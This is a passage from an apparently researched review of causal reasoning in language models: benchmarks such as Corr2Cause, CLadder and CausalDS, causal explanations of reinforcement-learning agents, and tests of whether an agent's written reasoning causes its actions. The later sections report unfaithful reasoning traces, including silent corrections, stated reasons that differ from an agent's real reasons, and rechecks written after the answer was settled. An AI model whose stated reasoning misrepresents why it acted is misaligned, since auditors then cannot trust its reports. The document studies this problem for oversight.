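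Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the causal fact appeared in its training data. They call such models "causal parrots". Their argument starts from the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, under which observations alone generally can't settle questions about interventions. But text also reports what people have learned from experiments, so a model trained only on text can pick up a causal fact as a pattern of words. Zečević and colleagues concede that two of the three things needed to prove the conjecture are close to impossible to check, since researchers would have to identify where the causal facts in the training text came from and show that repeating them was the best way to reduce training error.

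Their experiments gave mixed support. They told models, for example, that A causes B and B causes C, and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of such questions correctly. Another test used invented words (Quab, Blaong and Wahrg), so the training text could not contain causal facts about them. GPT-3 got none of six right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4's two errors in that test came on questions that included real concepts, such as melting poles, where it used outside information instead of only what the question stated. The sample is tiny, but the result fits badly with the strictest form of the conjecture.

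In another test, close to what an auditor would care about, the models had to reconstruct small known causal graphs from variable names alone. On five graphs, GPT-4's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented arrows) was between 0.51 and 0.64. With GPT-3, rewording the question from "are X and Y causally related?" to "does X cause Y?" could considerably change the graph it produced.

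Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, thought that models could answer from existing causal knowledge, much like a group of domain experts, but could not yet discover new knowledge or support high-stakes decisions with enough precision. Their view of recall still seems sensible. A model might well know that late parcels annoy customers, but it has no existing knowledge to draw on about whether a particular shop's new refund form delays its parcels.

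### Inferring structure from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Corr2Cause to separate inference from recall. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then presents a causal claim, and the model must judge whether the claim follows. Each question has two to six variables, none hidden.

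Suppose that courier strikes and wrong addresses are unrelated, but each is correlated with late parcels. If no other variables are involved, the only causal graph that fits has strikes and wrong addresses both directly causing lateness, so the claim "strikes directly cause lateness" follows.

Suppose that strikes, late parcels and angry messages are all correlated, but once we know whether a parcel was late, knowing whether there was a strike doesn't help us predict an angry message. Strikes may cause late parcels, which cause angry messages. But the same correlations would appear if angry messages delayed parcels and late parcels caused strikes, or if late parcels caused both strikes and angry messages. Strikes do cause late parcels in the real world, but that doesn't follow from the correlations. Corr2Cause names its variables A, B, C and so on, so that a model can't use everyday knowledge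 to guess the answer.

About 85% of the claims don't follow, so a program that rejects every claim is right that often. Jin and colleagues therefore report an F1 score, from 0 to 100, that measures only how well a model identifies the valid claims. Random guessing scores 20.4. The best of 17 language models scored 33.4. GPT-4 scored 29.1, and it was right about one time in five when it accepted a claim.

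Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the best score to 94.7. Jin and colleagues then reversed the alphabet in the test questions, so A became Z and B became Y, and the same model's score fell to 67.9. When they reworded the claims instead, it fell to 55.5. Valid inference doesn't depend on the letters, so the model must have learned something about the benchmark's phrasing.

Results improved once researchers broke the problem into steps. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, led five models through a standard algorithm one question at a time. All five did better, and the results held up when the variables had new names. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, then tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. With the whole algorithm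 described in one prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. With a separate prompt for each of four stages, they scored 83.8 and 79.8. The stages were:

1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link wherever the two are independent, either outright or given some of the others.
2. Find the common effects, as with lateness in the first parcel example.
3. Work out which other arrows those findings force.
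4. Check whether the claim holds in every graph that remains.

This is a large improvement on 2023. However, the prompts supplied the method, and in the four-stage version ordinary Python code passed the results between stages. The scores therefore show that these models can carry out a causal discovery procedure fairly reliably when given one. They are weaker evidence that a model can recognize on its own when its data can't determine the direction of a causal arrow.

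### Calculating effects

CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, tests calculation. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it as combining a causal graph, a question about the graph, a program that computes the correct yes-or-no answer, and a template that puts the problem into ordinary language. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels and usually supply the probabilities, so the hospital problem would fit in easily. The original paper made cautious claims about its results, but later work often treated high scores as proof of causal reasoning.

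Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined the benchmark with 9,866 newly generated questions. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers, and whether it contained words like "increase". These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| System | All questions | Average treatment effect | Deterministic counterfactual |
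|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on surface features | 86.8 | 96.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.0 |

GPT-5.5 did just as well when nonsense words replaced the familiar names (94.1%) and when the causal relations contradicted common sense (95.2%), so recall of causal facts can't explain its score. But the random forest's 87% shows that a system can do well without any causal reasoning. Many of the questions about average treatment effects give the outcome rates without and with treatment and ask whether treatment would raise the rate. Comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. In the hospital problem, comparing the raw rates of 72% and 58% would give the wrong one. The answer to another type of question depends only on whether it asks if X affects Y or if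 X does *not* affect Y.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph and the background conditions lowered five leading models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models were most likely trained on CLadder questions and learned patterns in how they were generated.

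That goes somewhat further than the evidence. A model without the numbers can still guess sensibly from what the variables mean, but this doesn't show how it answers when it has them. The random forest also did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules settle what would have happened, while GPT-5.5 got 94% of them right when it could reason first. The patterns the random forest used can't explain that result, though subtler ones might. The safest conclusion is that CLadder can no longer distinguish a model that calculates its answers from one that has learned patterns in the benchmark.

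A second benchmark, *CounterBench* (2025), contains 1,200 formal counterfactual questions, and most models did no better than guessing when it came out. In Clarke and colleagues' test, with prompts that asked for a one-word answer, GPT-5.5 scored at chance (50.3%) even with reasoning switched on. If the skill behind its CLadder score were general, it should have carried over to such similar questions. But the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so its answers are also partly predictable from surface features, and a low score on it is hard to interpret too.

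### Agents with data and code

An agent at work would usually have a dataset and be able to write a program, and it would sometimes face a question that has no answer. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this situation. Each task includes a story, a table of data generated from a hidden structural causal model, and a question. The agent can run code in an isolated container. If the graph and the data can't determine the effect, the correct response is to abstain.

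One of the stories is about irrigation and soil erosion. Farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate. Nobody has measured how easily water passes through the soil, which affects both whether they irrigate and, directly, how much the soil erodes. Statisticians call the subsidy an instrument because it affects erosion only by changing irrigation. With further assumptions, an analyst can use it to estimate irrigation's effect on erosion at farms that irrigate because of the subsidy, but this graph doesn't determine the average effect across all farms.

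All 12 agents recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they could tell whether an effect could be calculated. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the right-or-wrong tasks on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90.4% on a harder one. The others passed 59.2% to 81.4% on the first exam and 47.4% to 85.4% on the second. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be calculated when it couldn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. CIVeX, the graph-based check on proposed actions, uses a separate program to decide whether an effect can be calculated.

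Scores stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed only the stories and variable names. Failures in running code were the rarest errors. The agents were worse at judging the uncertainty of their estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and three quarters of the misses were intervals centred on the right value but too narrow. Over ten attempts at the same tasks, the correctness of Astra's answers hardly varied, while the models GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 often switched between right and wrong answers, so an auditor who gets one confident answer from a model like these two should ask again.

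The near-perfect graphs are less impressive than they sound, because the stories state what causes what. Corr2Cause supplies the correlations, and CLadder supplies the graph. None of these scores measures how well a current model draws a graph from variable names alone, which is the task in the prompt at the start of this section. An auditor should treat arrows a model draws this way as suggestions to test.

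### Reasoning about the world and reporting one's own causes

A strong model can therefore help check a causal argument, especially if the graph comes from somewhere else and the model can run code. These benchmarks provide no evidence that a model that reasons well about causes will also be right about the causes of its own decisions, because they only compare its answers with a causal model of an invented world.

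Suppose the hospital's agent recommends the drug and explains that severity is a confounder and adjusting for it gives 70% against 60%. The explanation is true of the hospital, but the prompt also mentioned that the senior consultant likes the drug, and the agent may have recommended it for that reason. To find out, an auditor would have to change the figures and the consultant's opinion one at a time, as in the refund example. The agent's skill at causal inference doesn't help the auditor tell which reason led to the recommendation, and it would make an explanation written to justify the consultant's preference more convincing.

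The parrots argument is stronger here than it was for altitude and temperature, because a model's training text contains many explanations of confounding but can hardly contain a record of why this particular network gave this particular answer. Clarke and colleagues found some evidence of what a model's answers depend on by deleting single words from questions. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but when they cut "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong almost every time. The word is irrelevant to the calculation, so an auditor reading a correct derivation of the answer would see no sign that the answer depended on it.

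## How can a causal model explain a trained agent's actions?

An auditor who doubts an agent's own account of a decision can build a causal model from outside and use it to explain the decision. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. The agent is usually "model-free", meaning it learns which actions lead to high reward without explicitly learning how its environment works. It therefore has no causal model to inspect, so someone else has to build one.

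### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) presents an action influence model, which is a structural causal model with an action attached to each arrow. The paper's main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train soldiers and attack each other. The model has nine variables, and the agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a marine, or attack. Marines come from barracks, and the number of supply depots limits how many marines there can be.

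The researchers draw the graph by hand. An arrow labelled "train marine" runs from barracks to army size, because barracks add nothing to the army until the agent trains a marine in them. A variable that several actions can change has a separate equation for each action.

The equations come from the agent's training. Each time the agent acts, the program stores the state before, the action, the reward and the state after. It then uses regression to fit only the equations that belong to that action, so building a depot updates only the equation for the number of depots. In most of the environments tested, a simple linear regression was good enough.

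The program answers "why did the agent build a supply depot?" by following the arrows from the action to the rewards. Another depot allows a larger army, a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings, and the agent gets rewards for destroying them. If the chain is long, the program reports only the beginning and the end.

Answering a "why not" question takes two causal chains, one for the action the agent took and one for the alternative. Suppose the user asks why the agent built a depot rather than barracks when it has one depot, two barracks and an army of 22. The program uses its equations to find a state in which building barracks would have been the best choice. That state has three depots and is otherwise the same. The program then compares the two chains and keeps only the difference, which is one depot against three. The user reads that building a depot is more desirable,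 in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This explanation omits the two depot counts, although they are the easiest part to check.

### What the explanations did for 120 people

Madumal and colleagues first tested, without human participants, whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. Their program compares each variable with the value its equation gives, finds the variable with the biggest gap, and predicts the action attached to that variable. This assumes the agent is trying to play optimally. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. In five standard test environments, the best version of the equations scored between 56.9% and 86.0%. The lowest score was for a two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method can't handle properly.

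They then recruited 120 people online and put 30 in each of four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing, and those in the explanation groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. Next they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

| What the group received | Mean score out of 16 |
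|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations from a more detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Statements of which variable an action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people who only saw the video had learned very little. The causal group did significantly better than the video group (p = 0.006) and the group that got statements about variables (p = 0.034). Counting "I don't know" as wrong, the causal group got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right and the video group about 4.2. The group that got the more detailed graph did not do significantly better than any other group, so adding causal detail helps only up to a point.

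Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. The causal explanations scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the statements about variables on completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. They scored 0.4 points higher on helping people understand the agent, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.316).

The effect on trust was not significant on any of the four measures, which covered confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust takes more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft player. If it was a poor player, an explanation that made people trust it would have been harmful.

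### A good reason for an action may not be the agent's reason

The central objection to action influence models is that every arrow in them describes the game, not the agent. For example, depots allow larger armies no matter who is playing. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up paper by the same group, acknowledges this. Because the equations model the environment and not the policy, the explanations show why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it.

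Suppose one agent builds a depot whenever its army gets close to the limit, and another builds one at fixed times in the game. If both build a depot in the same state, and the equations are accurate, the program will give the same explanation for both actions. It would also give that explanation for an agent that built depots at random, because the graph always has a path from depots to the reward. This kind of "why" answer can't be wrong about the agent because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

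Similarly, a causal graph in which refunds affect customers' moods, and moods affect ratings, would explain any refund as a way to get a better rating, whether the agent bases refunds on lateness or on anger.

A "why not" answer is more useful because it implies that, under its policy, the agent would have built barracks if it had had three depots. An auditor could put the agent in that state and see what it does. The method doesn't include this test, since it gets the figure of three from the equations.

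### Adding a copy of the policy

The distal explanations paper tries to answer the objection by adding a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The tree is trained on the agent's recorded states and actions, so it imitates the policy. To keep the tree readable, the paper allows it no more endpoints than the agent has actions.

In one example, the tree's reasons for building a depot are that the army has four units and there is one barracks. The program compares these reasons with the causal graph. It keeps the army size and drops the number of barracks because that number isn't on the path from depots to the reward.

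This filter makes the explanation more sensible but could make it less faithful. The tree is the only part of the method that describes the policy, and the number of barracks was one of the conditions that led to its choice. If the refund agent responded to anger in the customer's message, the tree might pick this up, but the filter would remove it because a refund can't change a message that the customer has already sent. The filter is most likely to remove reasons that make no sense for the task, which an auditor would want to see.

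The tree predicts the agent better than the equations did. It was right 97.4% of the time in StarCraft II, up from 94.7%, and it beat the best equations in all five other environments. But it is only a copy of the agent, and as in the refund log, two rules can agree on every recorded case and give different reasons. The tree's counterfactuals also describe the tree rather than the agent. In an example with three barracks, the program explains why the agent didn't build another by lowering the number to 1.99, just past a threshold in the tree, where the tree predicts building one. The agent never faces that state because the game has no fractional barracks.

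"Distal" refers to a later action that the current one makes possible. The researchers had collected 240 explanations of agents' behaviour from 30 people, who often mentioned what the agent would do next. Their program therefore uses another network to predict the later action and adds it to the explanation. For example, it explains that the agent trains a marine "to enable" an attack.

In one study, 90 people each saw three scenarios and got a different kind of explanation for each. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly.

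| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | 50–53% (the paper gives both figures) | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but they beat ordinary causal explanations only in the collaborative one. In that scenario, participants had to decide what they should do next, while in the other two they had to predict what the agent would do. The large gain is therefore evidence that distal explanations help people work with an agent, but weaker evidence that they help people predict it.

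The study also only weakly supports the earlier result for ordinary causal explanations. These explanations did significantly better than no explanation in only one scenario, the attack, and even that difference was slightly short of significance in a second statistical test (p = 0.056).

### Learning the graph from data

Both methods need someone to draw the causal graph. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) use a program to infer the graph from the agent's recorded experience. The program draws an arrow from a current variable to a next-step variable if the current variable still helps predict the next-step variable once all other current variables are known. The direction of each arrow is certain because arrows only run forward in time.

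Neural networks then learn the equations, including how much each variable matters under each action. To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps with the agent's policy and traces the paths from the action to the reward. In an artificial environment where Yu and colleagues knew the true causal dependencies, this method identified 99.3% of them correctly. A version that skipped the search for a graph identified 90.0% correctly, and in a StarCraft task its explanations included the claim that the number of supply depots naturally increases over time.

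In that task, the agent had 15 minutes to produce as many marines as it could. The program correctly found that barracks require a depot, that marines come from barracks, and that depots limit the number of marines. Its graph had no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues think that the agent hadn't tried building workers often enough for the program to detect the connection. If so, an auditor could use the error to learn what the agent rarely tried in training.

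A missing arrow doesn't show that an outcome was unimportant to the agent, though. In a simulated moon landing, the program found nothing that affected whether the craft came to rest, and Yu and colleagues conclude that coming to rest was not an important consideration in the agent's policy. But the recorded flights may have contained too little evidence of what brings the craft to rest, and the agent could still have learned its way of landing because training rewarded it for coming to rest.

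Yu and colleagues also train agents on experience simulated by the causal model, and argue that this makes the explanations more faithful. It should help somewhat, since an agent is less likely to rely on a connection that was missing from its simulated experience. But the trained policy is a separate network that, unlike Cox's advertising program, doesn't use the causal graph to choose actions.

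The method also needs a short list of variables to start from. StarCraft's interface provides hundreds, too many for the program to search, so Yu and colleagues chose six.

### Modelling how the agent calculates

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, model the calculation that produces the policy. Their framework is mainly for planners that work with a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions, the probability T that an action in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R for ending up there. The planner works out how much each state is worth:

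V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the possible next states, assuming the agent takes the best available action. Because γ is less than 1, later rewards count for less. Nashed and colleagues treat the rewards, probabilities and values as variables in a structural causal model, with the agent's action as the outcome. They can then ask, for example, whether a car would still have changed lanes if the reward for driving fast had been lower.

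The central objection is much weaker for an agent that does choose its actions this way, because the causal model describes how the agent reached its decision. This is true even if the planner's probabilities about the road are wrong, since the planner still used them to decide.

Another version of the framework keeps the policy fixed and changes features of the state, such as the distance to the car in front, to see whether the action changes. This works even when the policy is a neural network, and it is the same kind of test as rewriting the angry messages to the refund agent. When there are too many combinations of features to try them all, Nashed and colleagues test a sample.

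A responsibility score measures how much each cause contributed. The score is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that have to change before this one makes a difference. Suppose the shop's rule is "refund if late or angry", and a customer with a late parcel sends an angry message. Lateness would make a difference only if the message were calm, so k is 1 and lateness has a responsibility of 1/2. Anger has the same score. Under the rule "refund if angry", anger would have a responsibility of 1, and lateness would not be a cause. The score therefore counts both causes under the first rule, even though changing either one alone would not affect the refund.

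The choice of definition still affects the explanation. Nashed and colleagues compared two definitions of responsibility and a Shapley-value method in four environments, and the lists of most important variables differed by roughly 10–20% on average. Two auditors could therefore examine the same policy and report somewhat different causes without either making a mistake.

### Explanations of self-driving cars

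Nashed and colleagues also ran two studies, each with about 200 people, who watched clips of a simulated car on a motorway. In one, participants ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car. They preferred causal explanations to those from simpler methods that used the same kind of information. One simpler method explained that the car moved to the right lane because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was two seconds from a collision and the right lane was empty.

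In the other study, half the participants imagined being a passenger, and half imagined being a driver who could take over. Both groups tended to agree somewhat that the explanations increased their trust and understanding. But everyone received an explanation after every clip, so the study had no comparison group without explanations. Neither study had people predict what the car would do.

Other cars make a self-driving car's actions harder to explain, because the right action depends on what the other drivers do next. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called CEMA for these situations. CEMA needs a model that can predict how the scene might develop, but it doesn't need a fixed causal graph. It uses the model to sample many alternative versions of events, then identifies and ranks the main causes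 of the car's decision.

In the full paper, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA's explanations with ones written by people. They collected 1,308 human explanations of 14 driving scenarios. For each scenario, they pooled the 25 best-rated with five from CEMA, and participants rated a random ten from the pool. CEMA's explanations scored as high as the good human ones and increased trust in self-driving cars.

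This result is impressive for the clarity of the explanations, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful. The people who wrote the human explanations presumably had only the driving to go by, so matching them means giving an account that sounds right to an onlooker, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. Gyevnar and colleagues separately reported that CEMA correctly identified the causes of the car's decisions, even with many other vehicles around. That result matters more to an auditor than the ratings.

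### Predicting an agent and understanding it

A recent evaluation supports treating these questions separately. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) tested descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems. They found problems with the faithfulness of the causal explanations in a functional evaluation, which doesn't rely on people's opinions. In the part with human participants, how useful people found the explanations depended on whether the aim was to predict the agent or to understand it.

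The earlier StarCraft study showed signs of this difference. Causal explanations improved people's predictions but did not significantly improve their ratings of how well they understood the agent.

Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation can be useful without describing the policy exactly. Madumal and colleagues say they only want equations that are good enough to explain particular actions. A well-trained agent usually takes actions that increase its reward, so a model of which actions increase reward will often predict what the agent does. That may be enough for someone playing alongside the agent, and getting 5.5 predictions right instead of 4.2 is a modest but real improvement.

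The reply is weaker for an auditor, because the predictions depend on the agent being good at its task and acting for the reasons the task provides, and an auditor is often looking for an agent for which this isn't true. The agent that builds depots by the clock might be easy to predict in ordinary games, where the clock and army size usually rise together. To catch it, an auditor would have to change the clock, leave the army alone, and see whether the agent still builds a depot. The StarCraft studies asked people to predict what the agent would do in clips of it playing, so someone with the wrong idea of its reasons could still have scored well.

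## Does an agent's stated reasoning cause its action?

An agent built on a language model usually writes some reasoning before it acts. The refund agent might write, "The parcel came three days late. The rules allow refunds for late parcels. I will approve this one." Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. It looks like ideal evidence for an auditor because it is readable and comes before the refund. The trace could also influence the action, since it is part of the network's input when the network chooses what to do. But the customer's message is part of that input too, and the network might respond to its angry tone regardless of what the trace contains about the parcel.

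An auditor can find out more by changing the trace and seeing whether the action changes with it.

### Changing one step

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) treats an agent's reasoning trace as a structural causal model. The query and the network's weights are set outside the causal model. Each reasoning step depends on the query and the earlier steps, with some randomness, and the answer depends on the query and all the steps. To test step k, the auditor replaces it with a step that contradicts it, written do(sₖ = s′ₖ), and the agent then writes new later steps and a new answer.

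In this model, one arrow runs from the query to the answer without passing through any of the written steps. If the query determines the answer entirely through that arrow, the written steps have no effect on the answer.

Suppose the auditor changes "The parcel came three days late" to "The parcel came on time", but leaves the delivery record, which the agent can also see, as it was. The agent might do any of the following:

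- refuse the refund, which shows that the edited step influenced the decision
- grant the refund without comment, as if nobody had changed anything
- write "Actually, the record shows that the parcel was late" and grant the refund

An agent that corrects the error reaches the same decision as one that ignores it, even though the correction may be what led to the refund. A test that compares only answers would therefore give the careful agent the same bad score as an agent whose reasoning has no effect on its decision.

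Khanzadeh ran the test on an agent based on GPT-4o, reversing the first step of its reasoning. Another language model rated the similarity of the new answer to the old one from 0 to 1, and the agent's faithfulness score was 1 minus that rating. Khanzadeh counted a violation if the answers were nearly the same despite a strong edit. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for maths. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, and its new answer still had a similarity of 0.97 to the original.

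The paper also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and went back to its original view, so Khanzadeh's term for such traces, "reasoning theater", is too strong. Editing the first step leaves the agent the most room to do this. The numbers are also doubtful. The paper describes 500 queries but later gives an overall violation rate of 77% for 30 traces, and the three category rates are only possible with at least 40 traces in total. The difference between maths and general knowledge is still believable, because a model can recall what causes global warming without reasoning but usually has to work out a sum.

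### Open and silent corrections

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tries to distinguish models that correct an error openly from models that do so silently. Its benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code and law, each paired with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues insert the argument at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They count only cases where the argument contradicts the model's original view, because otherwise they could learn nothing from an unchanged answer.

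To count as faithful, a model has to be coherent. Its reasoning, explanation and answer must agree, both with and without the inserted argument, unless it points out what was wrong and justifies the change. The inserted argument must also have an effect, by changing the position the model takes in its later reasoning or in its answer. Under these rules, the refund agent would score as follows:

| What the agent does after the edit | Project Ariadne | RFEval |
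|---|---|---|
| Accepts the edit and refuses the refund | Faithful | Faithful |
| Grants the refund without comment | Unfaithful | Unfaithful (incoherent, no effect) |
| Points out the error and grants the refund | Unfaithful | Unfaithful (coherent, no effect) |

RFEval therefore records whether a correction was open or silent, but its overall score counts both as failures. Counting every open correction as a pass would also be wrong, because the agent may have already decided on the refund and written the correction to match. An auditor could edit the correction too, but the agent might then correct that edit.

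Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The best model was faithful 73% of the time and the worst 26%. Most of the unfaithful outputs were incoherent after the inserted argument. Some models contradicted the argument immediately without explanation, and others took one position in their reasoning and a different one in their answer.

Scores were lowest for code (24%) and maths (28%), which seems to conflict with Khanzadeh's finding that maths answers depend most on the trace. But a model can depend on its trace and still fix a mistake without mentioning it. Han and colleagues think this happens more in maths and code because the model must correct even a single error before it can finish the problem.

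Training also seems to affect faithfulness. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the faithfulness score from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. This kind of reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct answers in the right format, so it doesn't penalize a model for correcting itself without saying so. Han and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and faithfulness after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. An auditor therefore can't treat high accuracy as evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful.

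This test is much harder to run on closed models because their developers often prevent customers from editing the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed argument into a conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's writing.

### Robots and cars

Researchers can compare a robot's written reasoning with its physical movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a policy that controls a simulated robot arm. The policy repeatedly receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a short piece of reasoning, and produces the next ten movements. The main test used ten tasks in the same scene, so the policy couldn't identify the task from the image alone.

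Trinh and colleagues swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

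When the instruction was wrong, replacing wrong reasoning with correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks. Nothing else in the input specified the right goal, so the reasoning must have influenced the movements. It didn't control them completely, however. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but success was still 38 points below it. The wrong instruction probably still affected the movements directly. Some of the improvement may also have come from removing the wrong reasoning, since the researchers didn't test a wrong instruction with no reasoning.

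Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got an apparently opposite result with the same policy. In 100 simulated episodes, they kept the instruction correct and changed only the reasoning. The policy succeeded 86% of the time with its original reasoning, 87% to 91% with claims in it reversed, 90% with gibberish in its place, and 91% with no reasoning. None of the differences was significant. Even changing "grasp" to "release" did not detectably lower the success rate. The edits changed 19% to 27% of the gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text called for.

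The policy often failed to follow its unedited reasoning too. When it wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper made the matching movement 9% of the time, made the opposite movement 15% of the time, and hardly moved the other 76% of the time.

The two results are compatible. Karnik and colleagues left a correct instruction in place, which could serve as a backup cause, like Billy's rock. Trinh and colleagues also found that wrong reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points on three other sets of tasks, where success depended less on language. Karnik and colleagues' 100 episodes were too few to detect a drop of that size. An auditor who edits only the reasoning may therefore conclude that the reasoning has no influence when the agent gets the same information elsewhere.

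Karnik and colleagues found a clearer effect in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy. In one scene, as the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, the policy wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted reasoning that called for a stop, the car slowed down. They also trained a separate model to guide the policy towards correct reasoning as it wrote. On 300 difficult clips, this reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method raised the accuracy of the robot arm's claims about what it was holding from 69% to 90%, but the arm's success rate stayed at about 78%.

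Even in driving, the link between reasoning and action is unreliable in unusual situations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies, including Alpamayo 1.5, on 66 driving scenes to which an image generator had added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The reasoning and the planned path both responded properly in only 4.5% to 7.6% of scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing.

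The best of the four was a policy that Foutter and colleagues trained to keep its reasoning consistent with the camera image and the planned path. It led by about five scenes to three, and the judge was an AI model, so this is only weak evidence that such training helps.

Consistency between an agent's reasoning and its action doesn't prove that the reasoning influenced the action. A driving policy could choose its path directly from the image and write reasoning that happens to match. If the reasoning determines the path, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning should make the car plan a right turn.

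### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Part of a reasoning trace may come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested this by stopping the model after each sentence, making it answer immediately, and recording its confidence. Confidence usually rose suddenly rather than gradually. A single sentence often took the model from having no firm answer to having its final one, a point they call the commitment boundary. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

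Scalena and colleagues tested three open models on maths, logic and science problems. Google's gemma-4 often settled on its final answer after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models went on to express doubts and recheck their work, but their answers stayed the same. The researchers call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the decision without affecting it.

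They then made small random changes to the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because, when the changes came before the boundary, the model had to answer at the boundary, with no later text in which to recover. Still, the gap is large, and an auditor shouldn't take "let me double-check" as evidence that a check affected the answer.

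However, "epiphenomenal" may overstate the case. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, even if finding one would have led the model to change it. And changing half of the later numbers did alter 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues also dropped problems that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so the results cover only problems where reasoning helped.

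### Text the model would not have written

An edited reasoning trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's response may show how it handles strange text rather than how it normally makes decisions. Scalena and colleagues cut traces short instead of editing them, partly because the results of an edit depend on how the model interprets it. But cutting has a similar weakness, since a model doesn't normally have to answer in the middle of its reasoning.

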